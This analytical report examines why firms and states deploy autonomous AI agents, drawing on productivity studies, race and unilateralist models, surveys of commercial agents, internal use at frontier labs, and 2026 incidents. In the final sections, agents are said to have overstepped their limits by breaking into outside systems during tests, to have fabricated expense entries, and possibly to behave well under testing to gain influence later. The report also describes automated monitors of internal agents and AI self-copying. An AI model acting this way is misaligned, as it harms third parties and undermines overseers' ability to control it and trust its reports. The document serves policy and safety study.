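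The extra code also had to be reviewed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company automated much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

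Much work remains between a pull request and a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

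| Stage of production | Output after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Most of these increases came from autocomplete and supervised agents. Together they had already raised commits by 140%, and agents that work alone brought the increase to 180%. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 20% with supervised agents, which accounts for roughly the whole 30% increase, so autonomous agents seem to have added few releases so far. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in the main app marketplaces but no increase in total use of new apps. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

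### Why more code brought few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still do the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. Elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value below 1 means that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Sytsma treats people and agents as perfect substitutes, for which the elasticity is infinite.

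Let θ be the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more code. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no extra human effort, unlimited code can raise the stage's output by a factor of at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3). If θ is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. This ceiling resembles the limit in Amdahl's law, and it would disappear if people and agents were perfect substitutes.

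The two estimates are compatible because they describe different agents. The agents on GitHub wrote code and pull requests but left the last stages to people, while Sytsma's agents can do every stage. Firms would need agents that could also decide which code is good enough, when to release it and perhaps what to build to achieve gains close to Sytsma's. Each stage that people still do makes automating the earlier stages less valuable, so firms have a reason to automate that stage too. The company that He and colleagues studied automated much of its code review.

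### Who receives the gain

A large gain to society isn't necessarily a large gain to the firm that builds the agent. Suppose output rises from $100 to $208 when the agents arrive, as in the earlier worked case, and competitive markets pay each input for what it adds. Owners of capital then receive $69 instead of $33, human workers receive $46 instead of $67, and whoever supplies the agents receives the remaining $92. Wages would recover if owners built enough new machines and buildings, but Sytsma doesn't model how an economy divides its income.

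The developer wouldn't keep all of the $92 either, because it has to pay for chips, electricity and data centres. It may then lose most of what is left to competition. If an agent does $100 worth of work for a customer and costs $10 to run, society gains $90. A developer with no competitors could charge nearly $100 and keep almost all of the gain. If several developers offered equally good agents, the price would fall towards $10 and most of the gain would go to customers. Those customers may have to pass the gain on to their own customers, since a company whose rivals use the same agents can't keep its prices high for long. This could be one reason many workers report higher productivity while few companies report higher profits, although the McKinsey survey can't test it.

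Agents may also make markets more competitive. Hadfield and Koh note that an agent shopping for someone can search more easily than a person and may have more information about what is on offer, which forces sellers to compete harder. But they cite experiments in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, so sellers could sometimes benefit at buyers' expense.

Some of the gain comes from other companies' sales. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build the software itself with coding agents. The organisation saves money and the developer of the coding agent may earn a little more, but a software company loses a sale.

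### Investing before profits appear

Despite the flat profit figures, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its investment in AI over the next year, although one in five said running costs were already limiting use. Investing more can be reasonable because AI tools still cost little compared with wages. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. If a developer costs an employer $12,000 a month, the tool pays for itself once it makes the developer's work about 7% more valuable. An improvement of that size would be hard to detect in a large company's accounts.

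The benefits may also take time to arrive. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI and then kept rising, roughly doubling after nine months by one estimate. Better models appeared during the same months and may explain some of the later rise. The researchers compare the delay to the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought gains only after companies had reorganised their work and staff had learned new skills. A company that waited for proof of profit would be late to start reorganising and training.

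The investment can be worthwhile for a developer even if it will probably fail. Suppose a new agent costs $1 billion to build and has a 20% chance of earning $10 billion in five years. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that chance is worth about $1.24 billion today, so the developer should go ahead despite an 80% chance of earning nothing.

The developer also needs to keep only a small part of society's gain. Sytsma's median estimate of the value of bringing agents forward by a year is about 40% of GDP, or $11 trillion for the United States, excluding growth that agents didn't cause. A developer that did this and kept 1% of the value would earn $110 billion. That figure depends on all of the model's generous assumptions, including that agents are safe and can do every job, but an investor could find the bet attractive even if they thought those assumptions only somewhat likely.

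## Why competition and the number of builders make release more likely

Investors may have good reason to fund an agent, but its builder still has to decide whether to let it act outside the laboratory. Carlsmith considered a system that will seek power in ways its makers never intended, and asked why anyone would deploy it when it could ruin them along with everyone else. He uses "deployment" to mean the point at which a system leaves testing and gains influence in the world, which includes some internal use as well as release.

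### What goes into the decision

One reason is that builders may not know how their system will behave after release. A system can pass every test and still meet situations in use that no tester thought of. A sufficiently capable system might also behave well during testing because deployment would give it more influence. Whether its builders notice depends on their tools, how hard they look and their experience with earlier systems.

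Carlsmith lists the benefits that attract decision-makers to deployment: profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, and the chance to cure a disease or solve another social problem. Competition also makes them want to keep up with a rival or stop it from deploying first. Even a dangerous system can bring some of these benefits, since a company can earn money from an agent for a year before the agent does any damage. The downsides, which can be large, include lost customers, lawsuits, a damaged reputation and harm to the decision-makers' own families. For example, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

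Because of these costs, Carlsmith doesn't expect anyone to deploy a system that obviously misbehaves. Few people would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats. He worries more about systems that are useful and appear safe.

Decision-makers may also ignore costs that fall on others. Let q be a company's confidence that its agent is safe, B what the company earns if that is true, and K the harm that the company itself bears if it isn't. Release pays when:

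q × B > (1 − q) × K

Suppose the company would earn $100 million from a safe agent, while an unsafe one would do $10 billion of harm. If the company had to pay for all of the harm, it would need to be 99% sure of the agent's safety before releasing it. If it had to pay for only a tenth, 91% would be enough. A company that was 95% sure would then release the agent, although the expected harm of $500 million is more than five times its expected earnings.

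But outsiders may also receive much of the benefit, as customers do when developers compete on price. If the agent were worth $1 billion to society and the company kept $100 million of that, society's threshold would also be 91%. External costs lead to too much release only when outsiders' share of the harm is larger than their share of the benefit.

Carlsmith compares the problem to carbon emissions, where emitters don't pay for most of the damage. He notes that a large enough AI disaster would also hit the people who caused it, and sooner than climate change would. Still, each deployment may add only a little danger, and small risks accumulate when many people take them. And some people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory or a cause.

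### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

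A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. However, the AI also becomes riskier by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at:

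s = µ / (e × n)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams take every precaution if the formula gives 1 or more.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety. One team can cut its safety by 0.01, gain 0.01 from winning more often, and lose only 0.005 from the extra risk. It makes the cut, its rival does the same, and both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%, and each team's expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

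The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if teams know only their own skill | Risk if teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams reduces the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than skimping on safety. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 2.1% for two teams to 0.5% for five. This is because only unskilled teams take risks, and an unskilled team is less likely to be the best of five than the best of two.

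Lower enmity always makes the race safer. But a company can have high enmity even if nobody there dislikes the rival, because it can't lose more than it owns. If either losing the race or causing a disaster would bankrupt the company, its shareholders lose about the same amount in both cases, and e is close to 1, even though a catastrophe is far worse than losing a market.

Whether secrecy makes a race safer depends on whether rivals can respond to what they see. In the race model, teams choose only once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint. The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's skill, because a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut safety, and one that knows its own skill is low has a reason to gamble. Under those conditions, publishing scores for AI models would make the race more dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard,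 and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this problem in its model of a race by assuming that rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities only after a delay, when the firm deploys them. It also assumes that those capabilities bring no profit or risk before deployment. The delay is realistic, but the assumption of no risk is doubtful because an agent can harm outsiders while the firm is using it internally.

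### How much the race might speed up development

In Gan's model, companies develop AI faster than is good for them as a group. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use for making models more capable. Slower development gives safety research more time, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every company's business. But a company that develops AI sooner is more likely to win a large commercial prize.

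A developer will accept another month of delay if the month reduces risk by enough. Gan calls the required reduction a hurdle. Under a common rule that binds everyone, the hurdle is just the discount rate r, since delay only postpones the profits. For a developer racing against others, the hurdle is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of developers, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each developer counts only its 1/N share of the risk it creates. The second term represents the business a developer can take from rivals. With three developers, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, or 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

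The next table gives Gan's results for the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
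| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. These figures therefore aren't forecasts. The model shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a fast race, not that competition is that strong. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce the assumed race.

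Catastrophe can remain likely even when developers spend more on safety. When Gan made all three developers spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they also raised their spending on capability from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development.

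Gan also found that developers would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. In practice, developers publish late and leave out some research, so they would still race to some extent. The model also omits foreign rivals and people outside the industry who could copy published work. Publishing findings may slow a race among a few developers while increasing the number of people who can build and release an agent.

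### Races between states

A state may care more than a company does about its position relative to rivals. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. In this model, if safety work slows capability growth, each state does as little of it as possible. That conclusion is nearly assumed, because the formula has no term for a catastrophe. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a future one.

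*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes the danger of racing into account and argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. A state receives 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing has a safety level of 0.85, compared with 1 under a moratorium. If both states pause and have an even chance of winning, each can expect 1 − W/2. A state that was certain to win by racing could expect 0.85, so breaking the moratorium would be worthwhile only if W were more than 0.3. The decision is harder if the rival is already racing, because pausing alone doesn't remove the danger the rival creates.

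The two papers disagree mainly about how bad defeat would be compared with a catastrophe, which officials may misjudge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable. It also predicts that racing would promote secrecy and make joint safety research harder, which would leave each side uncertain about the other.

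Many of these models also have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race between the United States and China, but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be players too. It assumes that both sides learn about safety at the same fixed rate, so neither can become safer by investing more.

### One mistaken actor among many

Release can become too likely even if nobody is racing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several well-meaning actors who can each take a step that affects everyone. Each judges independently whether the step would do good, and acts if it thinks so. If the step is harmful, most may decide against it, but a single overoptimistic actor can still take it.

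If each of N actors has an independent chance p of making this mistake, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 actors each have an independent 5% chance of mistakenly releasing an agent, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Halving either the number of actors or each actor's chance of a mistake lowers it to 40%.

In the paper's model, p, the chance that each actor judges the step beneficial, depends on how harmful the step is relative to the typical error in people's estimates. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, p is 16%, and with four actors there is a roughly even chance that at least one takes the step. If the harm is about 1.6 standard deviations, p falls to 5%. The curse is therefore worst for steps that are mildly harmful or hard to evaluate, because few actors would mistake an obviously disastrous step for a beneficial one.

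Developers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because many developers use the same safety tests and read the same research. Suppose half of the variance in each developer's error comes from a source they all share.

| Actors | Chance that each would release | Share of the error in common | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | None | 64% |
| 10 | 5% | None | 40% |
| 20 | 2.5% | None | 40% |
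| 20 | 5% | Half | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | All | 5% |

Shared judgement makes it less likely that anyone releases but doesn't change the average number of releases. With 20 actors who each have a 5% chance of releasing, that average is one, however much of their error is shared. If there is at least one release, the average number is about 1.6 when the errors are independent, about three when half of the error is shared, and 20 when all of it is shared. Shared judgement is therefore more reassuring when a single release would do most of the harm, as with open weights that anyone can copy, than when harm grows with the number of agents in use.

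An earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) notes that self-interested actors may overestimate their own benefit, or estimate it correctly and still harm everyone else. Actors may also excuse themselves by saying that somebody else will release anyway. With 20 independent actors, each can expect a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 will do so. If a second release would add no harm, the actor's own release seems to do only 38% of the damage it would otherwise do. This makes release look more acceptable to all of them, and so more likely.

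Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors correct for the curse by sharing their evidence, voting, or acting only if their estimate of the action's value is well above zero. In one worked example, four actors should each require an estimate one standard deviation above zero. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they stopped research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines. But the same arithmetic also makes unanimous agreements harder to reach. If a pause needs the consent of all 20 developers and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing, it has a 64% chance of failing.

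The forum post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people often treat the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all actors alike. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational actors could avoid it without communicating, but doubt that real people can do the necessary calculation. Another post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points to their concession that individuals who defied their contemporaries have often brought progress. They add that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been too conformist, in which case the curse was a useful correction. The historical record is also a weak guide to agents that nobody can withdraw once released, because societies could learn from most earlier mistakes and try again.

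### Why the race may not go to the bottom

Drug companies also profit from being first, yet they don't compete by abandoning safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, attribute this mainly to regulation, liability, self-regulation and customers, which together make unsafe products expensive for their makers. In the two-team race above, a law requiring s to be at least 0.9 would cut the risk from 50% to 10% without changing either team's chance of winning, so both teams should want it. Carlsmith accepts the comparison with drugs and cites a 2020 report by Hunt on possible "races to the top".

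Whether AI has a similar floor is less clear. Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argued that these forces were weaker for AI because buyers and regulators can't easily judge a system's safety and much of the harm falls on third parties. They also doubted that being first always matters. A company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if this advantage is large enough, companies have little reason to hurry. This seems plausible for agents, since other companies would learn what to avoid from the first serious accident.

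Rivals may also copy caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, which gives a cautious player some influence. But players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. In a similar game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Over the expected nine rounds, a company that always chose the unsafe option would advance 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one that always chose the safe option. A company that stays cautious after falling behind will therefore lose unless its rival slows down.

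In Gan's model, when one developer holds back, its rivals slow down slightly if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, but speed up if it is small. A larger act of restraint does slow rivals in Gan's main case, though they only partly match it. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be more likely when developers trust one another, share both the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, and have little to gain by breaking an agreement or to lose by keeping one that others break. A small group of companies that can check on one another could meet these conditions more easily than hundreds of anonymous programmers.

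Good defences would make a single release less important. If they contained nine out of ten harmful releases, the chance of at least one uncontained release among 20 independent actors would fall from 64% to 9.5%. Carlsmith gives the example of a laboratory that notices its system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. A system that had copied itself to an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. He also expects early failures to serve as warnings, but doubts that warnings are enough. A scientific consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, yet more than 30 years later the problem was still getting worse.

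### Predictions for companies, states and loose groups

The explanations predict different behaviour, so evidence about who releases what can help to choose among them.

| Explanation | Companies | States | Loose groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| External costs | They test more when they would have to pay for the harm | They take more risk when the harm would fall on foreigners | They release with less confidence in safety, because they have little money to lose |
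| Race | They test less when a close rival is about to launch | They cut precautions when defeat seems as bad as disaster | They have little reason to hurry unless they want to be first |
| Unilateralist's curse | The effect is small while few companies can build the agent | One state can block a treaty that needs unanimity | The most optimistic member releases, and release becomes more likely as the group grows |

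Under the race explanation, pressure from rivals should make companies release agents sooner, but lead states to build and use them without releasing them. This is because a company usually has to sell its agent to profit from it, while a state can benefit from using one secretly. A company could also keep its agents private if they were worth more to it in its own research than as products.

Evidence that companies keep their testing periods just as long when a rival is about to launch would count against the race explanation. The pauses in training that some developers announced in 2026 are a more direct test, because if the race explanation is right, rivals will slow down only partly, if at all. In loose groups, if the first to release are usually people who sincerely believe release is beneficial and have nothing to gain from it, the unilateralist's curse explains their behaviour better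 than competition does.

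## Companies: what they build, use themselves and sell

Most companies that use AI agents did not train the models inside them. A few frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable models and also sell finished agents. Other firms, including HubSpot and Perplexity, buy access to those models and write a harness around them. Many more companies are deployers, which use agents that somebody else built.

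Frontier developers earn money from autonomy because they charge for computing, by subscription or by the token, and an agent that works for hours uses far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. If an agent misbehaves, the developer's whole business may suffer, because the same model usually runs many of its products. Authorities may also investigate the developer. According to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models.

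A firm that builds an agent on another company's model earns fees by saving customers work, but it pays the model's developer for each step the agent takes. The developer also sets the prices, and the firm depends on it for reliability and much of the agent's safety. Other companies whose services the agent uses can object to it too. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, didn't identify itself as an agent.

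A company that uses an agent saves staff time but bears many of the agent's mistakes directly. BCG's *When AI Acts Alone* (2025) describes an expense-claims agent that made up plausible entries, including fake restaurant names, when it couldn't interpret the receipts. BCG also cites a survey in which only 10% of companies let agents make decisions, and expects that share to reach 35% within three years.

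### What agents on sale may do without approval

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey of commercial agents. It catalogues 30 prominent general-purpose agents that were available to the public on 31 December 2025, so it omits products launched in 2026. The researchers read public documentation and invited the developers to correct it, but did not test the agents' behaviour.

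Their scale grades autonomy by the user's role, unlike the scale of Mitchell and colleagues. That role ranges from directing the work and making the decisions at level 1 to only watching at level 5.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual autonomy | Typical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | Levels 1 to 3, with some functions higher | Some coding tools ask before they edit files or run commands |
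| Browser agent | 5 | Levels 4 to 5 | Some ask only before risky steps, such as logging in or paying |
| Business workflow agent | 13 | Often levels 3 to 5 once running | The customer sets triggers and permissions in advance |

The business agents come closest to running persistently. On six platforms, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, an agent can wait for an event such as a new email and deal with it without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval. ChatGPT Agent asks for confirmation before it completes a purchase, whereas Comet had no comparable step and gave users little chance to intervene before it finished.

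Level 5 autonomy can still be delegated autonomy. A HubSpot customer decides which event should start the agent and what it should then do, even if nobody watches it work. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of the high-level objectives they looked for, but in practice an agent met this criterion if it could reliably make three tool calls unaided and accept a task without step-by-step instructions. Inclusion in the Index is therefore no evidence that an agent could run a business for months.

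The documentation for 20 of the 30 agents described a way for users to pause or stop them. Staufer and colleagues found none for Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx or n8n, all of which can act autonomously. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, so a company with fifty agents must interrupt all of them to stop one.

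Responsibility is also harder to assign when several companies contribute to an agent. OpenAI supplies the models for Breeze, HubSpot runs the platform, and the customer writes the agent's instructions. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. Any of the three could cut the agent off, but the one best placed to notice a problem may not be able to fix it.

### What developers disclose about safety

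Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share missing was 66% for business agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications. Twenty-five agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and the researchers found documented testing by outsiders for only three.

Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because memory, tools and permissions can make the same model much more dangerous. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in one.

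Companies may have safeguards they haven't documented, and only four gave the researchers substantive comments. Still, the pattern fits the prediction that companies take more care when they expect to pay for harm. Large developers, which have the most to lose, disclose the most, while platforms for building agents often leave guardrails to their customers. But large developers also have more safety staff and receive more public attention, so the Index can't show which reason matters most.

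Third parties often can't tell that they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no default practice of telling users or third parties that the agent is an AI. Six presented themselves to websites much as a person's browser would. A website owner who wanted to block such an agent would first have to detect it.

### Why developers use agents internally

A developer can profit from an agent it never releases. If the agent helps the developer finish a better model six months sooner, the developer can sell that model before its rivals have anything comparable. Keeping the agent private also prevents rivals from using it in their research.

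Anthropic has made much the same case to investors. The filing for its planned stock market listing, quoted in Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, describes each version of Claude as helping to build the next. Anthropic's own use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, first exceeded its monthly staff costs (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September.

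Running Claude presumably costs Anthropic less than the list price, so these figures don't show what the company spends. But computers that run Claude for Anthropic's staff can't run it for customers at the same time. When computing power is scarce, the list price is a reasonable guide to the sales Anthropic gives up, and it would be unlikely to give them up unless it expected internal use to be worth more.

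OpenAI has published similar evidence. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher's agent usage was worth more than $600 a day at customer prices. The heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth a day.

Both companies also measure how much research their agents do, but they use different definitions. The definitions of Anthropic's figures come from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

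| Company | Figure for 2026 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| Anthropic | Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% | Claude does at least large parts of the work under close human direction |
| Anthropic | Claude is fully autonomous in none of the work measured | Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do, and building, testing and deploying a solution without a person |
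| OpenAI | It had an automated "research intern" by September | The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| OpenAI | Agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human work in mid-August | This compares agents' total running time, in eight-hour days, with staff's working time |

Only Anthropic's fully autonomous level would require Claude to choose what to work on, and Claude doesn't yet work at that level. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. 3.1 days of running time may not produce 3.1 days of useful work, since an eight-hour run that fails still counts as a full day.

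### How much these agents speed up research

METR's study of Anthropic is the best outside evidence that internal agents speed up AI development. According to Infobae, METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but was very uncertain about that share.

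The estimate relies largely on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the growth rate since October 2025 as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then without AI Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

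There are good reasons to think that the true acceleration is smaller. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. The result also depends partly on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times without the newest of them. Even thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who finds METR's conclusion unsurprising, accepts that public models alone could support a different account, with one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

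Staff impressions are a poor guide to how much AI raises productivity. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the sample size and how the company framed the questions.

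The volume of code is misleading too. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but METR's estimate of overall progress is only about double. Amdahl's law shows how both could be true. If one part of the work originally took about half the time, and AI made that part 45 times faster while the rest stayed the same, the whole process would be about twice as fast. This is a rough illustration, because the two figures have different starting dates and much of the extra code may be of little value. But it fits a report by The Decoder that human code review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

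Progress may also have sped up because of better training methods rather than AI agents doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models explain that earlier acceleration better than the one METR found, because METR's comparison period already included the first of them. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments as they used more agents, but they also had much more computing power, so the company can't attribute the whole increase to agents.

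A moderate acceleration therefore seems likely, though a 12-fold one doesn't. Outsiders can't settle the question because the companies control the evidence. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warned in January that public knowledge of automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure. METR's access was an improvement, though Anthropic could redact the results. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens.

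Even moderate acceleration makes internal use harder to oversee. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one action in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and sent about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, to people. These figures can't show how many harmful actions both systems missed.

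In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Harm to outsiders before release

In 2026, AI agents harmed third parties while developers were still training or testing the agents. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved about 700 OpenAI agents.

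Big Technology's *Here’s Everything OpenAI’s Bots (And Others) Have Hacked Or Considered Hacking* lists several others. Australia's prime minister accused OpenAI's agents of using a Medicare statistics website to break into the country's public health insurance system in June and reach files that were not public. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, records that the agent was carrying out a research task. OpenAI's agents also probed several US government websites and used login details they found online to get data from the Census Bureau. Nobody has shown that they stole private data from those sites. OpenAI has told dozens of third parties that its models may have bypassed their security or disrupted their services, and some had to fix changes made to their websites.

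During a test at Meta, the model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a real company's systems and made changes. Researchers had mistakenly connected the model to the internet and named that company as its target instead of an invented one. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Google has disclosed similar incidents, and Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* links to a report that Google's Gemini models had hacked other companies.

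Outside testers can have the same problem. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a cybersecurity test that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran in July. Agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%), although investigators found no resulting harm. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the 8% figure is not an estimate of how often products on sale misbehave.

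These agents generally overstepped while working on an assigned task, as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in the earlier cases, so the incidents are weak evidence that agents will adopt goals of their own. Some of the incidents, including Meta's, also resulted from ordinary human mistakes. Outsiders whose systems a private agent reaches never chose to deal with its developer and can't cancel a subscription in protest.

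Before the summer, records of AI incidents contained few cases like these. In MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database, only 2% of incidents happened before deployment. This may partly reflect who reports incidents, since customers and journalists see products but rarely tests.

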